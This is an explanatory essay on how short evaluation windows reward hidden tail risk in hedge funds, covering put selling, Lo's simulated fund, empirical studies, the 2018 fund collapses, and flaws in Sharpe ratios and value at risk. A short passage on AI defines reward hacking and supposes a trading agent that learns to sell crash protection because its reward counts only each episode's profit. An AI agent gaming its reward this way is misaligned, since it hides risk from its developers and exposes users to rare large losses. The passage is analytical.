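# How short evaluation periods reward hidden tail risk in finance, and what that implies for AI agents

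## What is hidden tail risk, and why does a short evaluation window miss it?

In finance, tail risk is exposure to a loss that is rare but very large compared with ordinary gains and losses. The name comes from the usual graph of returns, where most outcomes cluster around the middle and the extreme ones lie in the thin "tails". Taking on tail risk normally earns money, because someone who wants to be rid of the risk pays a small, regular sum to whoever will carry it. The carrier has a steady income as long as the rare event doesn't happen. Tail risk is hidden when the person judging performance cannot see it in the record or the reports they receive. Economists first studied the problem closely in hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment pools, and it drew much wider attention after the bank losses of 2008. The question now also arises for AI agents, because developers train and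 approve them on a measured record too.

Managers can always raise their returns by taking more risk, so investors compare them with rivals who follow a similar strategy. A manager who adds a risk that nobody sees will look better than those rivals. Most risks are hard to hide from investors who get regular reports, because they make returns swing from month to month. A risk that has no effect in most months is much easier to hide. Raghuram Rajan, then research director of the International Monetary Fund, made this argument before the 2008 financial crisis in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005). He gave the example of insurers and pension funds that sold guarantees against a company's default. They collected premiums in ordinary times and owed a very large sum if the company failed. An older example is holding Mexican pesos against US dollars. Investors earned the gap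 between the two countries' interest rates year after year, and lost heavily if Mexico devalued.

### Options, benchmarks and alpha

The textbook way to take on tail risk is to sell put options. A put option is a contract that pays its holder when a price falls below a set level, so the seller is insuring the buyer against a crash. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and an investor pays a premium of 1 for a put that pays out below 93. If the index ends above 93, the put expires worthless and the seller keeps the premium. If the index ends at 70, the seller owes 23.

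Selling such insurance is attractive because it can be expensive. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, priced a put for a very volatile fund with an expected return of 10% a year and a standard deviation of 75%. A guarantee that the fund would lose no more than 20% in a year was worth 15.4% of the fund's value. Lo also used a hypothetical fund to show that selling puts every month can produce a superb record.

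Investors judge a manager's record against a benchmark, a return they could have had without the manager's help, such as that of a share index or government bonds. Anyone can get the return of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from an index fund that charges a fraction of a per cent. Investors will pay a lot for alpha, which is return above what the risks taken would normally earn, because they usually read it as evidence of skill. *Bankers' pay is deeply flawed* (Rajan, 2008) lists only a few ways to earn alpha, among them a rare gift for spotting undervalued assets and the work of a venture capitalist who turns an inventor's idea into a company. Managers without such abilities can still produce fake alpha, which is apparent alpha that comes from hidden tail risk. The extra return is real, but it is payment for bearing the risk of a loss that has not happened yet, and it is wiped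 out when the loss occurs.

The difference between alpha and fake alpha matters a great deal in hedge funds because of how managers are paid. Under the usual "two and twenty" contract, the manager takes 2% of the money under management every year, plus 20% of any return above the benchmark. On a $100 million fund that earns 14% when the benchmark is 4%, the manager receives $2 million plus $2 million. If the fund then loses half its value, the manager gets no performance fee for that year but keeps the earlier fees. Foster and Young (2007) pointed out in *The Hedge Fund Game* that this pay-as-you-go feature encourages managers to pull high returns forward in time.

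### A strategy with no expected gain

A small invented strategy makes the problem concrete. Each month it gains 0.5% over cash with probability 99%, and loses 49.5% with probability 1%. (Cash here means a safe deposit or a short-term government bill.) Its expected monthly return over cash is

0.99 × 0.5% − 0.01 × 49.5% = 0.495% − 0.495% = 0.

So the strategy is worth nothing to an investor, on average, and it carries a lot of risk. If months are independent, the chance of getting through *n* months without a crash is 0.99 to the power *n*. The table shows that chance for four periods, along with what an investor would see in a crash-free record, one in which the rare loss has not yet happened.

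| Length of record | Chance that it is crash-free | Total gain over cash if it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 89% | 6% |
| 3 years | 70% | 20% |
| 5 years | 55% | 35% |
| 10 years | 30% | 82% |

The average wait for the first crash is 100 months, a little over eight years. After the crash, an investor who was there from the start is behind cash unless more than eleven crash-free years came first. Suppose the manager runs a $100 million fund and charges 2% of assets and 20% of returns above cash. A crash-free year then brings the manager about $3.2 million in fees, and the chance of such a year is 89%. Since the strategy earns nothing over cash before fees, investors on average pay those fees out of their own capital.

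The economist Peyton Young described a similar case in *Investors Need More Hedge Fund Transparency* (2008), a letter replying to Rajan's column. His hypothetical manager beats the S&P 500 by 5% a year while exposing investors to a 5% chance each year of losing everything. The manager has about a 60% chance of reaching ten years without that loss.

In real strategies, monthly gains vary, the size of the loss is unknown in advance, and the chance of a crash changes with the state of the market. The invented strategy is hard to detect even without these complications.

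### Why the window misses it

An evaluation window is the period over which someone measures performance before deciding on pay, funding or approval. For bonuses, it is commonly a year. A skilled manager who earns 0.5% over cash every month with no risk of a crash would have the same returns as the invented strategy over any window in which the strategy doesn't crash. No formula that uses only those returns can distinguish the two.

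A clean record is weak evidence of skill. The skilled manager was certain to produce one and the other manager was not, so it does favor skill, but only slightly. An investor who starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely should, after three clean years, put the chance of real skill at about 59%. That is a small gain over the initial 50%, though many investors would consider three years a decent test.

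This difficulty arises with lopsided returns in general. In the invented strategy, 99% of months are better than the true average. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (Taleb and Sandis, 2013) calculates this share for some standard distributions with a long tail of losses. For one that follows the "eighty-twenty" pattern, in which a few extreme cases account for most of the total, more than 90% of observations are better than the true mean. The average over a short record will therefore usually be too high, and a few more good months do little to correct it.

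In his column, Rajan compares judging a fund manager to judging somebody who writes earthquake insurance, where the assessor has to wait until earthquakes have occurred. Few investors wait that long. Rajan's 2005 paper observes that true performance emerges only over a period far longer than the horizon of the average manager's incentive pay. Foster and Young (2008) stress in *The Not-So-Real-McCoy* that outsiders are at a particular disadvantage, because a hedge-fund investor who cannot look inside the fund may need a very long time to tell true alpha from a run of luck.

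### Three routes to the same record

Hidden tail risk is sometimes a swindle. Foster and Young define a "con artist" as a manager who knows that he cannot generate excess returns and tries to persuade investors that he can. Selling puts suits such a manager because the premiums arrive at once and the strategy requires no insight into markets. Lo called selling puts with strike prices far below the market price a well-known trick of unscrupulous managers who want an impressive record quickly. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, a paper in the *Journal of Finance*, singles out strategies with very rare and large losses as especially good at disguising luck as skill.

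A manager can also produce the same record in good faith. Foster and Young describe an "unskilled manager" who wrongly believes he can beat the market, and they argue that he does investors as much harm as the con artist. Other managers may misjudge the risk itself. Rajan described managers who believe they have hedged, meaning that they hold positions whose gains and losses should offset one another. In the summer of 1998, after Russia defaulted on its government debt, investments that had seemed unrelated fell together, leaving people who thought they were hedged without protection. Taleb and Sandis write of both voluntary and involuntary risk hiding, and borrow the labels "crooks of randomness" and "fooled of randomness" for the people who do each.

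Outsiders find it very hard to tell which kind of manager they are looking at. Agarwal and Naik found in 2004 that many hedge funds that trade shares have returns resembling those of someone who sells put options. Foster and Young, who cite this finding, add that it does not prove the managers are consciously pursuing such a strategy.

Finally, the evaluator can select for hidden tail risk even when no manager has bad intent or bad judgement. Suppose a firm has 200 junior managers. Half of them happen to run the invented strategy, with no idea of its risk. The other half have modest but real skill and earn a safe 0.3% a month over cash. After three years, the firm promotes the 50 with the highest returns. About 70 of the tail-risk takers have not crashed, and each is 20% ahead of cash, while the skilled managers are all 11% ahead. All 50 promotions therefore go to people running a worthless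 strategy, even though the firm's rule looks sensible.

In this example, an attentive firm would notice that 30 managers had crashed and might start asking questions about the rest. But in real markets, a fall in share prices hits nearly all sellers of index puts in the same month, so before it happens there may be no failures to learn from. The evaluator sees a large group of people with excellent records, which seems reassuring.

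Choosing the fund with the best record misleads even when no fund carries tail risk. Lo considered a group of funds with no skill, each with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The Sharpe ratio is a fund's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. On average, the best of five such funds would show a ratio of 1.16 by luck, and the best of thirty would show 2.04. Tail risk makes this worse because it gives many funds flattering records at once.

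*Risk taking and gender in hierarchies* (2006) presents a model in which a firm promotes people on a noisy signal of their ability. At any stage where risk-takers are more likely than cautious people to survive, the surviving risk-takers have lower average ability than the surviving cautious people. In the long run, under common promotion standards, risk-takers are less likely to survive, and those who do have higher average ability. Promoting on results therefore need not favour bad risks forever, but with hidden tail risk, a career's worth of promotions can happen before the long run arrives.

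Evaluators reward managers who survive. Rajan's 2005 paper reports data on US mutual funds showing that a lot of money flows into funds that have beaten the market and only a little flows out of funds that have lagged it, despite little systematic evidence that past performance predicts future performance. Taleb and Sandis point out that if the money under a manager's control grows with each good year, the eventual crash comes when the most money is at stake.

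### Tail risk sold openly

Taking on tail risk can be a legitimate and useful service. Somebody has to bear the risk of hurricanes and market crashes, and some people will do it for a fee. Lo's example is catastrophe reinsurance, which insures insurance companies against disasters. Reinsurers hold the same kind of position that can ruin a hedge-fund investor, but they know how likely each kind of disaster is and how much it could cost them, and they hold enough capital to pay. Profits in a quiet year don't mislead people who understand the business, because they know the premiums are payment for covering future disasters.

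The invented strategy would be an acceptable investment on similar terms if the premium were higher, investors knew about the 1% chance of a loss, and there were enough capital to absorb it. At 0.5% a month, the premium pays nothing for the risk. The problem in the hedge-fund case is that investors don't know about the risk, and the manager is rewarded for skill before anyone can tell whether the manager has any skill.

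Real insurers fall somewhat short of this ideal. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal study of insurance for advanced AI, draws on Christopher Parsons's account of "underwriter hazard", which is the same problem as with hedge funds. Underwriters, the employees who decide which risks an insurer accepts, gain from signing up many customers now, and whoever holds the job later has to deal with the claims.

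### Four terms from AI

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight, using tools and adapting to what happens. It might trade shares or run a company's computer systems.

Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. The standard account is *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook. In the simplest case, the agent's objective is the expected sum of its rewards up to a final step.

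An episode is one bounded run of a task, such as a single game or one trip through a maze, over which that sum is taken. The next episode starts afresh, regardless of how the last one ended. An episode can therefore act as an evaluation window, because the sum excludes any loss that would come after the final step.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines reward hacking as maximising a proxy reward, the measurable stand-in for a goal, while degrading or bypassing the goal itself. In the textbook chapter's example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces as well as for winning might learn to capture pieces even at the cost of losing the game. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) credits Amodei and colleagues (2016) with recognising reward hacking as a practical safety problem, and Skalse and colleagues (2022) with formally defining it. A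 trading agent that learned to sell puts because its reward counted only each month's profit would be reward hacking if its developers wanted a good return over the long run.

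## How does selling crash protection produce an excellent track record?

Lo illustrated this point with a hypothetical fund called Capital Decimation Partners, which he simulated using actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund starts with $10 million. Each month, on the day the current options expire, it sells puts on the S&P 500 that expire within three months. The strike, the level below which a put pays out, is about 7% below the index. Traders call such a put "out of the money" because it would pay nothing if it expired today.

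An exchange requires anyone who sells puts to post margin, a deposit against possible losses, and this limits how many puts the fund can sell. Lo used the rules of the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which set the margin for each unit of the index at 15% of the index level, minus both the premium and the distance between the index and the strike. In Lo's trade table, the fund keeps about $1.66 of capital for every dollar of margin.

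### One month's trade

Lo published all the trades for 1992, beginning on 20 December 1991, when the index stood at 387.04. The fund sold 2,300 contracts with a strike of 360, expiring in March, for $4.625 per unit of the index. Each contract covers 100 units, so the fund took in $1,063,750. It needed about $6.07 million in margin.

By 17 January the index had climbed to 418.86. The puts were now much less likely to pay out, and their price had dropped to $1.125. The fund could have bought them back for $3.50 a unit less than it had received, which gave it a gain of $805,000, or 8.1% in four weeks. It then sold another 1,950 puts with a strike of 390.

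In that first trade, each point the index finished below 360 would have cost the fund $230,000. If the index had fallen 19% by the March expiry, to about 312, the fund would have lost the whole $10 million.

In October 1992, the index fell 2.6%, to 411.73. This was still above the 400 strike of the puts the fund had sold, so the fund owed nothing yet, but the price of those puts rose from $5.375 to $7 and the fund recorded a loss of 2.8%. The margin requirement also rose, leaving the fund with too little capital for its position, so it had to cut the position by about a fifth, from 2,370 contracts to 1,873. In November the index recovered, the price of the puts fell below $1, and the fund made 8.5%.

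(Lo's table contains an arithmetic slip. It credits the fund with $1,868,750 in total on the first batch of puts, and a seller can never make more than the premium, here $1,063,750. Lo seems to have counted the January gain of $805,000 twice. Correcting this lowers the return for 1992 from 46.9% to roughly 37%, and the eight-year total from 2,721% to around 2,540%. It makes no difference to the argument.)

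### Eight years of results

These are the results that Lo published for the fund and for the index.

| 1992–1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Sharpe ratio (annual) | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

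The fund made at least 22% in every calendar year. In 1994, when the index lost 1.6%, it made 33.6%. An investor looking at the record at the end of July 1998 would have seen only two losing months out of 79, with losses of 2.8% and 0.1%.

The fund then lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, nearly a third of its value in two months, while the index fell 8.9% and 5.7%. It still finished 1998 up 87.3%. It had made 68% by the end of July, so it was 15% ahead for the year even after both losses, and it then had its two best months of all, October (27.0%) and November (22.8%). Lo did not print the trades for 1998, but these gains probably had the same cause as those in the autumn of 1992, on a larger scale. Frightened investors pay much more for protection, so a seller who is still in business after a fall can collect very large premiums, and gains again when the market calms down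 and the puts lose their value.

Lo added in a note that the fund could hardly have continued after September without a massive injection of capital, and that in all likelihood it would have closed, as many real hedge funds did. It would then have missed the gains of October and November.

Its earliest investors would still have done well. Based on Lo's monthly figures, compounded and allowing for the slip, someone who joined at the start and left at the end of September 1998 would have had more than seven times the original money, against 2.6 times for the index. Someone who joined at the end of July 1998 because of the fund's record would have lost 32% by then. The 1990s were also a favorable decade for testing this strategy. The S&P 500 lost about a fifth of its value in a single day in October 1987, which would have been enough to wipe the fund out.

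### Do real hedge funds look like this?

Hedge funds can end up with much the same exposure as a seller of index puts, even though most don't make their money by selling them. Jurek and Stafford (2013), in *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, give merger arbitrage as an example. A merger arbitrage fund buys shares in a company that has agreed to a takeover, and earns a small gain if the deal goes through. Deals are more likely to fail when the stock market drops, so the losses cluster in bad markets. Similarly, a fund that lends to risky companies collects interest until a recession makes many borrowers default. Borrowing makes a fund's losses worse. After a loss, lenders and investors withdraw money, which forces the fund to sell when prices are low.

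Lo checked for this pattern by estimating separately how hedge-fund indices moved with the S&P 500 in rising and falling months from January 1996 to November 1999. The index for funds that buy emerging-market shares gained 0.16% for each 1% rise in the S&P 500 and lost 1.49% for each 1% fall. An investor who looked only at the rising months would have thought these funds barely moved with the US market.

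In *Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds* (2004), Agarwal and Naik tried to explain the returns of hedge-fund strategies as a mixture of ordinary investments and option positions. This is how they found the resemblance to put selling mentioned earlier. They also compared two ways of choosing a portfolio and found that the usual one, which considers only the average return and its variability, underestimates tail risk. Their alternative used expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst small fraction of cases. Jurek and Stafford object that the "out-of-the-money" puts in this study had strikes only 1% below the index. Such puts help show whether a fund falls faster than it rises, but they are a poor guide to what happens in a crash.

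Jurek and Stafford built a put-selling strategy and tested whether its returns could be told apart from those of the hedge-fund industry. Every month from January 1996 to December 2010, the strategy sold one S&P 500 put and held its capital in cash. They tried four versions, with strikes averaging between 4% and 13% below the index. To include realistic trading costs, they had the strategy always sell at the lower quoted price and buy back at the higher one. In one example, the strategy sold a put with a strike of 610 for $2.375 at the end of January 1996, when the index was at 636, and held about $302 of capital behind it. A month later it bought the put back for $1.875. Including interest on the cash, it made 0.6%.

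The industry's record over those fifteen years looked excellent. Before fees, the broad hedge-fund indices had Sharpe ratios about three times that of the S&P 500, and their worst fall from a peak was about 20%, compared with 50% for shares. Their alpha, as estimated by standard statistical models, was 7% to 10% a year before fees. The returns of the put-selling strategies followed almost the same path. These strategies lost money in August 1998 and the autumn of 2008, were roughly flat after the internet bubble burst, and did well in the boom years.

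Some of this fit is built in, because Jurek and Stafford chose how much the strategy borrowed so that its average return would equal that of the hedge funds. Better evidence comes from a test in which they set the borrowing using data up to June 2003, then measured returns from July 2003 to the end of 2010, a period that includes the financial crisis. For twelve indices of funds that mainly trade shares, portfolios built from the standard models fell short of the hedge funds by 2.1 to 8.8 percentage points a year. Put selling matched the average return of eleven of the indices and beat the twelfth.

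But when Jurek and Stafford added put selling to a standard model that already included other common risks, it explained nothing extra. They suspect a problem with the regressions, partly because hedge funds tend to report returns that are smoother than the true ones. Put selling also poorly matched the returns of funds that bet on currencies and interest rates or follow trends in futures markets. The resemblance seems real for funds that trade shares, but weak or absent for some others.

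The hedge-fund industry as a whole looks like a much less leveraged version of Lo's fund. Jurek and Stafford define leverage as the capital needed to guarantee the payout in full, divided by the capital the seller actually has. Capital Decimation Partners has a leverage of about 7, while the strategy that best matched the industry has a leverage of 2. In the January 1996 example, the index would have had to fall by about half to wipe out the seller. But it is hard to judge from an index of many funds how much leverage any single manager uses.

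*Tail Risk and Hedge Fund Returns* (Jiang and Kelly, 2012), a preliminary paper, covers 6,252 individual hedge funds from 1994 to 2009, including funds that had closed. Crashes are too rare to count directly, so Jiang and Kelly estimated the economy's tail risk, or how likely a crash was, each month from the most extreme daily price falls among all listed US shares. They then used the previous two years of returns to identify which funds tended to lose money when this estimate rose.

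The fifth of funds most exposed to tail risk later earned 0.85% a month, while the least exposed fifth earned 0.36%. This gap of about 6% a year hardly changed when Jiang and Kelly adjusted for the usual risk factors. They conclude that apparent alpha may be only a willingness to sell "earthquake insurance".

They also compared the losses of 603 funds that survived two crises. Each extra 1% a fund lost between August and December 1998 predicted another 0.56% lost between July 2007 and December 2008. Controlling for the fund's size, age, fees and recent returns reduced this to 0.37%, which was still statistically significant. The funds hit hardest in the first crisis had evidently not changed their business much. This test leaves out any fund that failed in the 1998 crisis.

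Jiang and Kelly found more exposure to tail risk in young funds and in funds whose managers had none of their own money invested. Both findings fit the idea that managers take tail risk to build a record quickly at other people's expense. But exposure was also higher in funds that did not borrow, which fits that idea less well, and all the fund characteristics together explained at most 11% of the differences in exposure between funds.

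### Could it be fair pay?

Many economists read this evidence as a risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding something that does badly when losses hurt most. A crash hurts most people's savings and often their jobs, so they will pay more than the expected loss to be rid of the risk. Whoever takes it on earns the difference on average. The evidence therefore doesn't prove that put sellers are cheating anyone.

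The data support this reading. The strategy in the previous section had an expected gain of exactly zero, so its profits before a crash only offset the expected loss from one. But in Jiang and Kelly's sample, the exposed funds came out ahead over a period that included two serious crises. Jurek and Stafford also conclude that index puts are somewhat "expensive", meaning that most sellers earned more than the risk seemed to require. They mention that the buyers and sellers who set the price may expect worse crashes than those in their model. Fifteen years of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because the answer depends on how often very rare events occur.

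Whether investors earned enough for bearing crash risk also depends on what else they owned. Jurek and Stafford considered a university endowment with 35% to 50% of its money in hedge funds and similar investments. Such an investor would suffer badly in a crash because its ordinary shares would fall at the same time. They calculated that it should have required 6.9% to 8.7% a year above the risk-free rate, but hedge-fund investors got a little over 6% after fees. Under the usual methods, the required return was 0% to 3%, so the managers appeared to have produced 3% to 6% of alpha. Under Jurek and Stafford's method, alpha was between −2.5% and −0.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

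If the return is payment for bearing crash risk, the strategy is much easier to justify than the fees, because investors can earn that return by selling index puts themselves or hiring someone to do it cheaply. Jurek and Stafford cite estimates of average hedge-fund fees between 3.4% and 4.3% a year. Investors paid those fees for skill. They may also have put more money into hedge funds because they expected protection when shares fell.

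### Three collapses in 2018

On Monday 5 February 2018, the S&P 500 fell about 4%, having already fallen sharply on Friday. Monday's fall was unpleasant for ordinary shareholders, but it wiped out some people who had been selling crash protection.

One of them was LJM, a Chicago firm that ran the mutual fund LJM Preservation & Growth alongside several private funds. LJM sold options on S&P 500 futures, mostly puts, and partly hedged them. Its strategy was close to that of Capital Decimation Partners. LJM had strong results through the crash of 2008 and advertised them. Assets grew from about $450 million in February 2016 to $1.3 billion two years later.

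Investors kept asking how much they could lose. In an April 2016 email quoted in a complaint by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2021), LJM's owner, Anthony Caine, called the honest answers "ugly" and added, "Hell I would run." The firm told investors that the mutual fund's worst daily loss would be about 20%, and that this figure came from testing the portfolio against past crises. According to the SEC, LJM's risk officer had instead doubled the fund's worst daily loss so far, about 9%, and rounded up. The firm did test the portfolio against past crises every day, and on many occasions those tests showed possible losses close to or above 100% of the fund.

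The SEC alleges that LJM then added to the risk. Markets were very calm in late 2017, so premiums were low, and the firm kept up its income by selling more puts with strikes closer to the market. Meanwhile, it assured clients that its risk was "consistent". One internal report estimated how much the mutual fund would lose if the index fell 5% and expected volatility rose by half. The estimate averaged 17.6% until September 2017 and had risen to 61.4% by the end of January 2018. That month the risk officer asked for permission to cut the positions. Caine refused because cutting them would have meant booking losses that the firm was unlikely to recover before the quarter ended.

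The index fell more than 6% in total on 2 and 5 February, and LJM's broker ordered the sale of all its remaining positions. The funds had lost over $1 billion, about 80% of their value. Caine received more than $15 million from the firms during 2017 and 2018, including over $5 million after the collapse. The CFTC (2021), which regulates US futures markets, brought parallel fraud charges. In June 2025 the defendants settled with the SEC, the securities regulator, without admitting or denying the allegations. The amounts in the SEC (2025) settlement notice total about $6 million, including interest and penalties.

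LJM's investors knew that it sold options, and its documents carried a standard warning that investors could lose everything. If the SEC's account is right, LJM hid the likely size of the loss and the fact that it was growing.

XIV also collapsed that day, though its risk had been much less hidden. It was an exchange-traded note, a debt security that trades like a share, issued by the Swiss bank Credit Suisse. Its value moved in the opposite direction to futures on the VIX, an index of how much volatility options traders expect. Holding the note was much like selling puts, with steady gains in calm markets and a heavy loss in a panic. The note rose for most of the period from 2010 to 2018.

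Credit Suisse warned buyers in the prospectus: "The long term expected value of your ETNs is zero" (quoted in the Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG*, 2021). It described the notes as a tool for traders who manage their positions daily, but many people held them for much longer. *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), published by the BIS, the bank that serves the world's central banks, likens such long-term bets to collecting pennies in front of a steamroller. Fortune (2018) reported that a man in Los Angeles bought $1,500 of a volatility note issued by Credit Suisse during that day's fall, betting that calm would return.

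XIV collapsed partly because issuers of products like it had to buy VIX futures at the end of any day on which volatility had risen, to keep their exposure on target. Other traders knew this, and the BIS reports signs that they started bidding up the price from about 3:30 p.m. The higher price forced the issuers to buy still more. At 4:08 p.m. about a quarter of the VIX futures market changed hands within one minute. By 4:15 the notes were worth just over $4, down more than 96% from the previous day's close by the court's account, though the BIS puts the fall at 84%. Credit Suisse ended the product and paid $5.99 a note to holders, who had lost about $1.8 billion.

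The investors who sued argue that the important risk was never disclosed. They say Credit Suisse had learned from three earlier episodes that its own purchases would crush the notes' price, sold millions more of them in the week before the collapse, and made at least $475 million from the collapse. The court revived part of the suit, but it had to assume these claims were true because it was deciding only whether the case could go on. The prospectus plainly disclosed the market risk, and many buyers ignored it. The court left the lower court to decide whether the bank had concealed its own part in the risk.

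OptionSellers.com, a Florida firm, collapsed in November of the same year. Its founder, James Cordier, sold options on commodities for wealthy clients. Bloomberg's *Founder of Stricken Hedge Fund Promoted Naked Option Selling* reports that he had recommended "naked", or unhedged, options in numerous articles and a book, and had told investors that they could produce consistent results. According to the trading site SteadyOptions, the firm had sold calls on natural gas, which lose the seller money when the price rises, whereas puts do so when it falls. The position ruined the firm when gas jumped to its highest price in eight years, a rise that the trade magazine Oil & Energy links to cold weather forecasts and very low stocks of gas.

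The strategy was public, so this was mainly a visible risk that clients underestimated. Many of them probably didn't realise that someone who sells an unhedged option can lose more than the money in the account. The firm's broker, INTL FCStone, closed out about 300 client accounts. Bloomberg's *Broker Seeks $35 Million From Customers of Wiped-Out Fund Manager* reported that the broker was then pursuing the clients for another $35.3 million.

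## Why do standard performance measures miss the risk, and how long a record would show it?

Investors usually compare funds by their Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. The standard deviation is the ratio's measure of risk and shows how widely the returns spread around their average. Analysts normally calculate the ratio from monthly returns and multiply it by √12 to get an annual figure.

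The invented strategy described earlier gains 0.5% over cash in 99% of months and loses 49.5% in the other 1%. Its average excess return is zero, so its true Sharpe ratio is also zero, and its standard deviation is √(0.99 × 0.5² + 0.01 × 49.5²), or about 5% a month. But in a record without a crash, the excess return is 0.5% every month, so the measured standard deviation is zero and the Sharpe ratio is infinite. With a single crash in five years, the annualized ratio would be about −0.2.

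Real funds' returns vary from month to month, so suppose the good months average 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 1%. Five crash-free years would then give an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.7. By comparison, *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) puts the S&P 500's ratio from 1926 to 2000 at 0.45.

### The returns that maximise the Sharpe ratio

Large gains raise the standard deviation just as large losses do, so some very good years can lower a fund's Sharpe ratio. Goetzmann and colleagues illustrated this with an imaginary analyst who knows in advance which companies in each industry will do best. Each year from 1981 to 1999, the analyst buys the better half of the shares in each industry and bets against the worse half. Spread equally across industries, this strategy made between 46% and 101% every year. Its Sharpe ratio was only 4.26, because the variation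 between those gains counts as risk.

A manager can therefore raise the ratio by giving up the best returns, and can get paid for doing so by selling options. Goetzmann and colleagues worked out the highest ratio that a manager with no skill could reach by trading options freely. For each possible outcome of the market, the portfolio's excess return should be

m + g × (1 − q/p).

Here m is the average excess return, p is the true probability of the outcome, and q is the price of a contract that pays $1 if the outcome occurs (ignoring interest). The positive constant g sets the scale. Suppose a crash has a probability of 1%, and people will pay 3 cents for each dollar of protection against it. Then q/p is 3, and the portfolio returns m − 2g in a crash. In a boom, people have less need of an extra dollar, so q/p is below 1 and the return is above average, but never above m + g. The distribution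 of returns has a truncated right tail and a fat left tail, which means the manager accepts a limit on gains and a small chance of a huge loss.

A manager can get most of the benefit by selling just two kinds of option. In one example, the index has an expected return of 15% and a volatility of 15%, cash pays 5%, and the one-year Sharpe ratio is 0.631. For each unit of the index, the manager sells 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below the starting price and 0.77 calls with a strike 12% above it. This raises the ratio to 0.743, close to the maximum of 0.748. An investor who trusted the maximum ratio would think the manager had added about 2 percentage points of return a year.

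These are true ratios, which give crashes their full weight, so a longer record would not remove the bias. With monthly returns, though, the bias is small, and the ratio in the same example can rise from 0.192 to 0.194 at most. A record that happens to contain no crash distorts the ratio much more, as the invented strategy shows. Goetzmann and colleagues warn that even several years may be a small sample for such strategies.

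According to a *Wall Street Journal* account, Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund, boasted in 1998 of "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry". Its manager, Conrad Seghers, told the Art Institute of Chicago that the fund could make 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets and would lose money only if the shares behind its options fell by more than 30%. His method appears to have included selling puts on US share indices. The museum lost nearly $43 million.

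Other common measures have the same weakness. Almost the same portfolio maximises the information ratio, which compares a fund with a risky benchmark instead of cash, and managers can make alpha as large as they like by borrowing more. Managers can also improve their Sharpe ratio by changing their risk partway through the period, borrowing heavily after a poor start and playing safe after a lucky one.

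### Value at risk

Banks and many funds report value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small, stated probability over a given period. If a fund's monthly value at risk is $10 million at the 99% level, the fund should lose more than that in only one month in a hundred, but the figure doesn't show how much more it could lose in that month.

For the original version of the invented strategy, the monthly value at risk at the 95% level is a gain of 0.5%, because only 1% of months are worse than that. Someone reading only this figure would think the strategy was riskless, and the figure would be the same whether a crash lost 20% or 90%. Over a full year, however, the chance of a crash is 11%, so the annual value at risk at the 95% level is a loss of about 47%.

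Both figures use the true probabilities, which real investors don't know. One common way to estimate value at risk is to count past losses, which leaves out the crash if the record doesn't contain one. Another is to calculate the average and standard deviation and assume that returns follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. For five crash-free years of the noisy version, this gives a monthly value at risk of 1.8% at the 99% level, but the actual crash is 27 times as large. Expected shortfall, which averages the losses beyond the threshold, would reflect the size of a crash only if the data included one.

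Lo also objects that value at risk combines the risk in calm and turbulent markets into one number. A fund with a weekly value at risk of $10 million might have one of $100 million when the S&P 500 falls by 5% or more, and $1 million otherwise. Lo does credit the measure with making institutions think about risk in a more disciplined way.

### How many clean months would be enough?

Suppose an investor wants to be 95% confident that a fund's monthly crash probability, *p*, is below some level. The chance of 60 straight months without a crash is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. So after five years without a crash, the investor can rule out only probabilities above about 4.9%, and at that probability the invented strategy would lose almost 2% a month on average.

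To rule out a crash probability of 1%, the investor needs 299 clean months, or nearly 25 years. (Dividing 3 by the probability gives a good approximation.)

Finding out whether the premium is high enough to compensate for the risk takes even longer, because the investor has to estimate the crash probability, not just set an upper limit on it. The natural estimate is the share of past periods that had a crash. Its standard error, or typical error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/T), where *p* is the true probability and T is the number of periods. If the true monthly probability is 1%, 33 years of data give a standard error of half a percentage point, so the plausible range is roughly 0% to 2%. At 0% the strategy earns 0.5% a month without risk, and at 2% it loses 0.5% a month on average.

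Lo made the same calculation for an event with a 5% chance of happening each year. To get the standard error down to one percentage point, an investor would need 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² = 475 years of data. Even then, the investor could say only that the probability is likely to be between 3% and 7%.

These figures are optimistic because they assume a constant crash probability. In 25 years a fund may change its strategy or its manager several times. A few years can also be too short to judge a fund with no hidden crash risk. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026) simulated three-year records for strategies with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, and some still lost money.

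### Choosing among many funds

If 1,000 managers run the invented strategy independently, about 547 of them will go five years without a losing month. If the funds that crash then close and a database drops them, it will list only the 547 survivors, each with a return of 6% a year over cash, although the expected return of the whole group was zero.

Lo found that few hedge-fund databases keep the histories of funds that have shut down, partly for legal reasons and because customers want managers they can still invest in. When Mila Getmansky, Peter Lee and Andrew Lo corrected for such biases in *Hedge Funds: A Dynamic Industry in Transition* (as reported by the investor website Shareholder Forum, 2015), the industry's average annual return since 1996 fell from 12.6% to 6.3%, while its volatility and worst losses increased. Goetzmann and colleagues suggest that the same bias could affect an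 entire market. A market that closes after a bad enough loss will have a high Sharpe ratio for as long as it exists.

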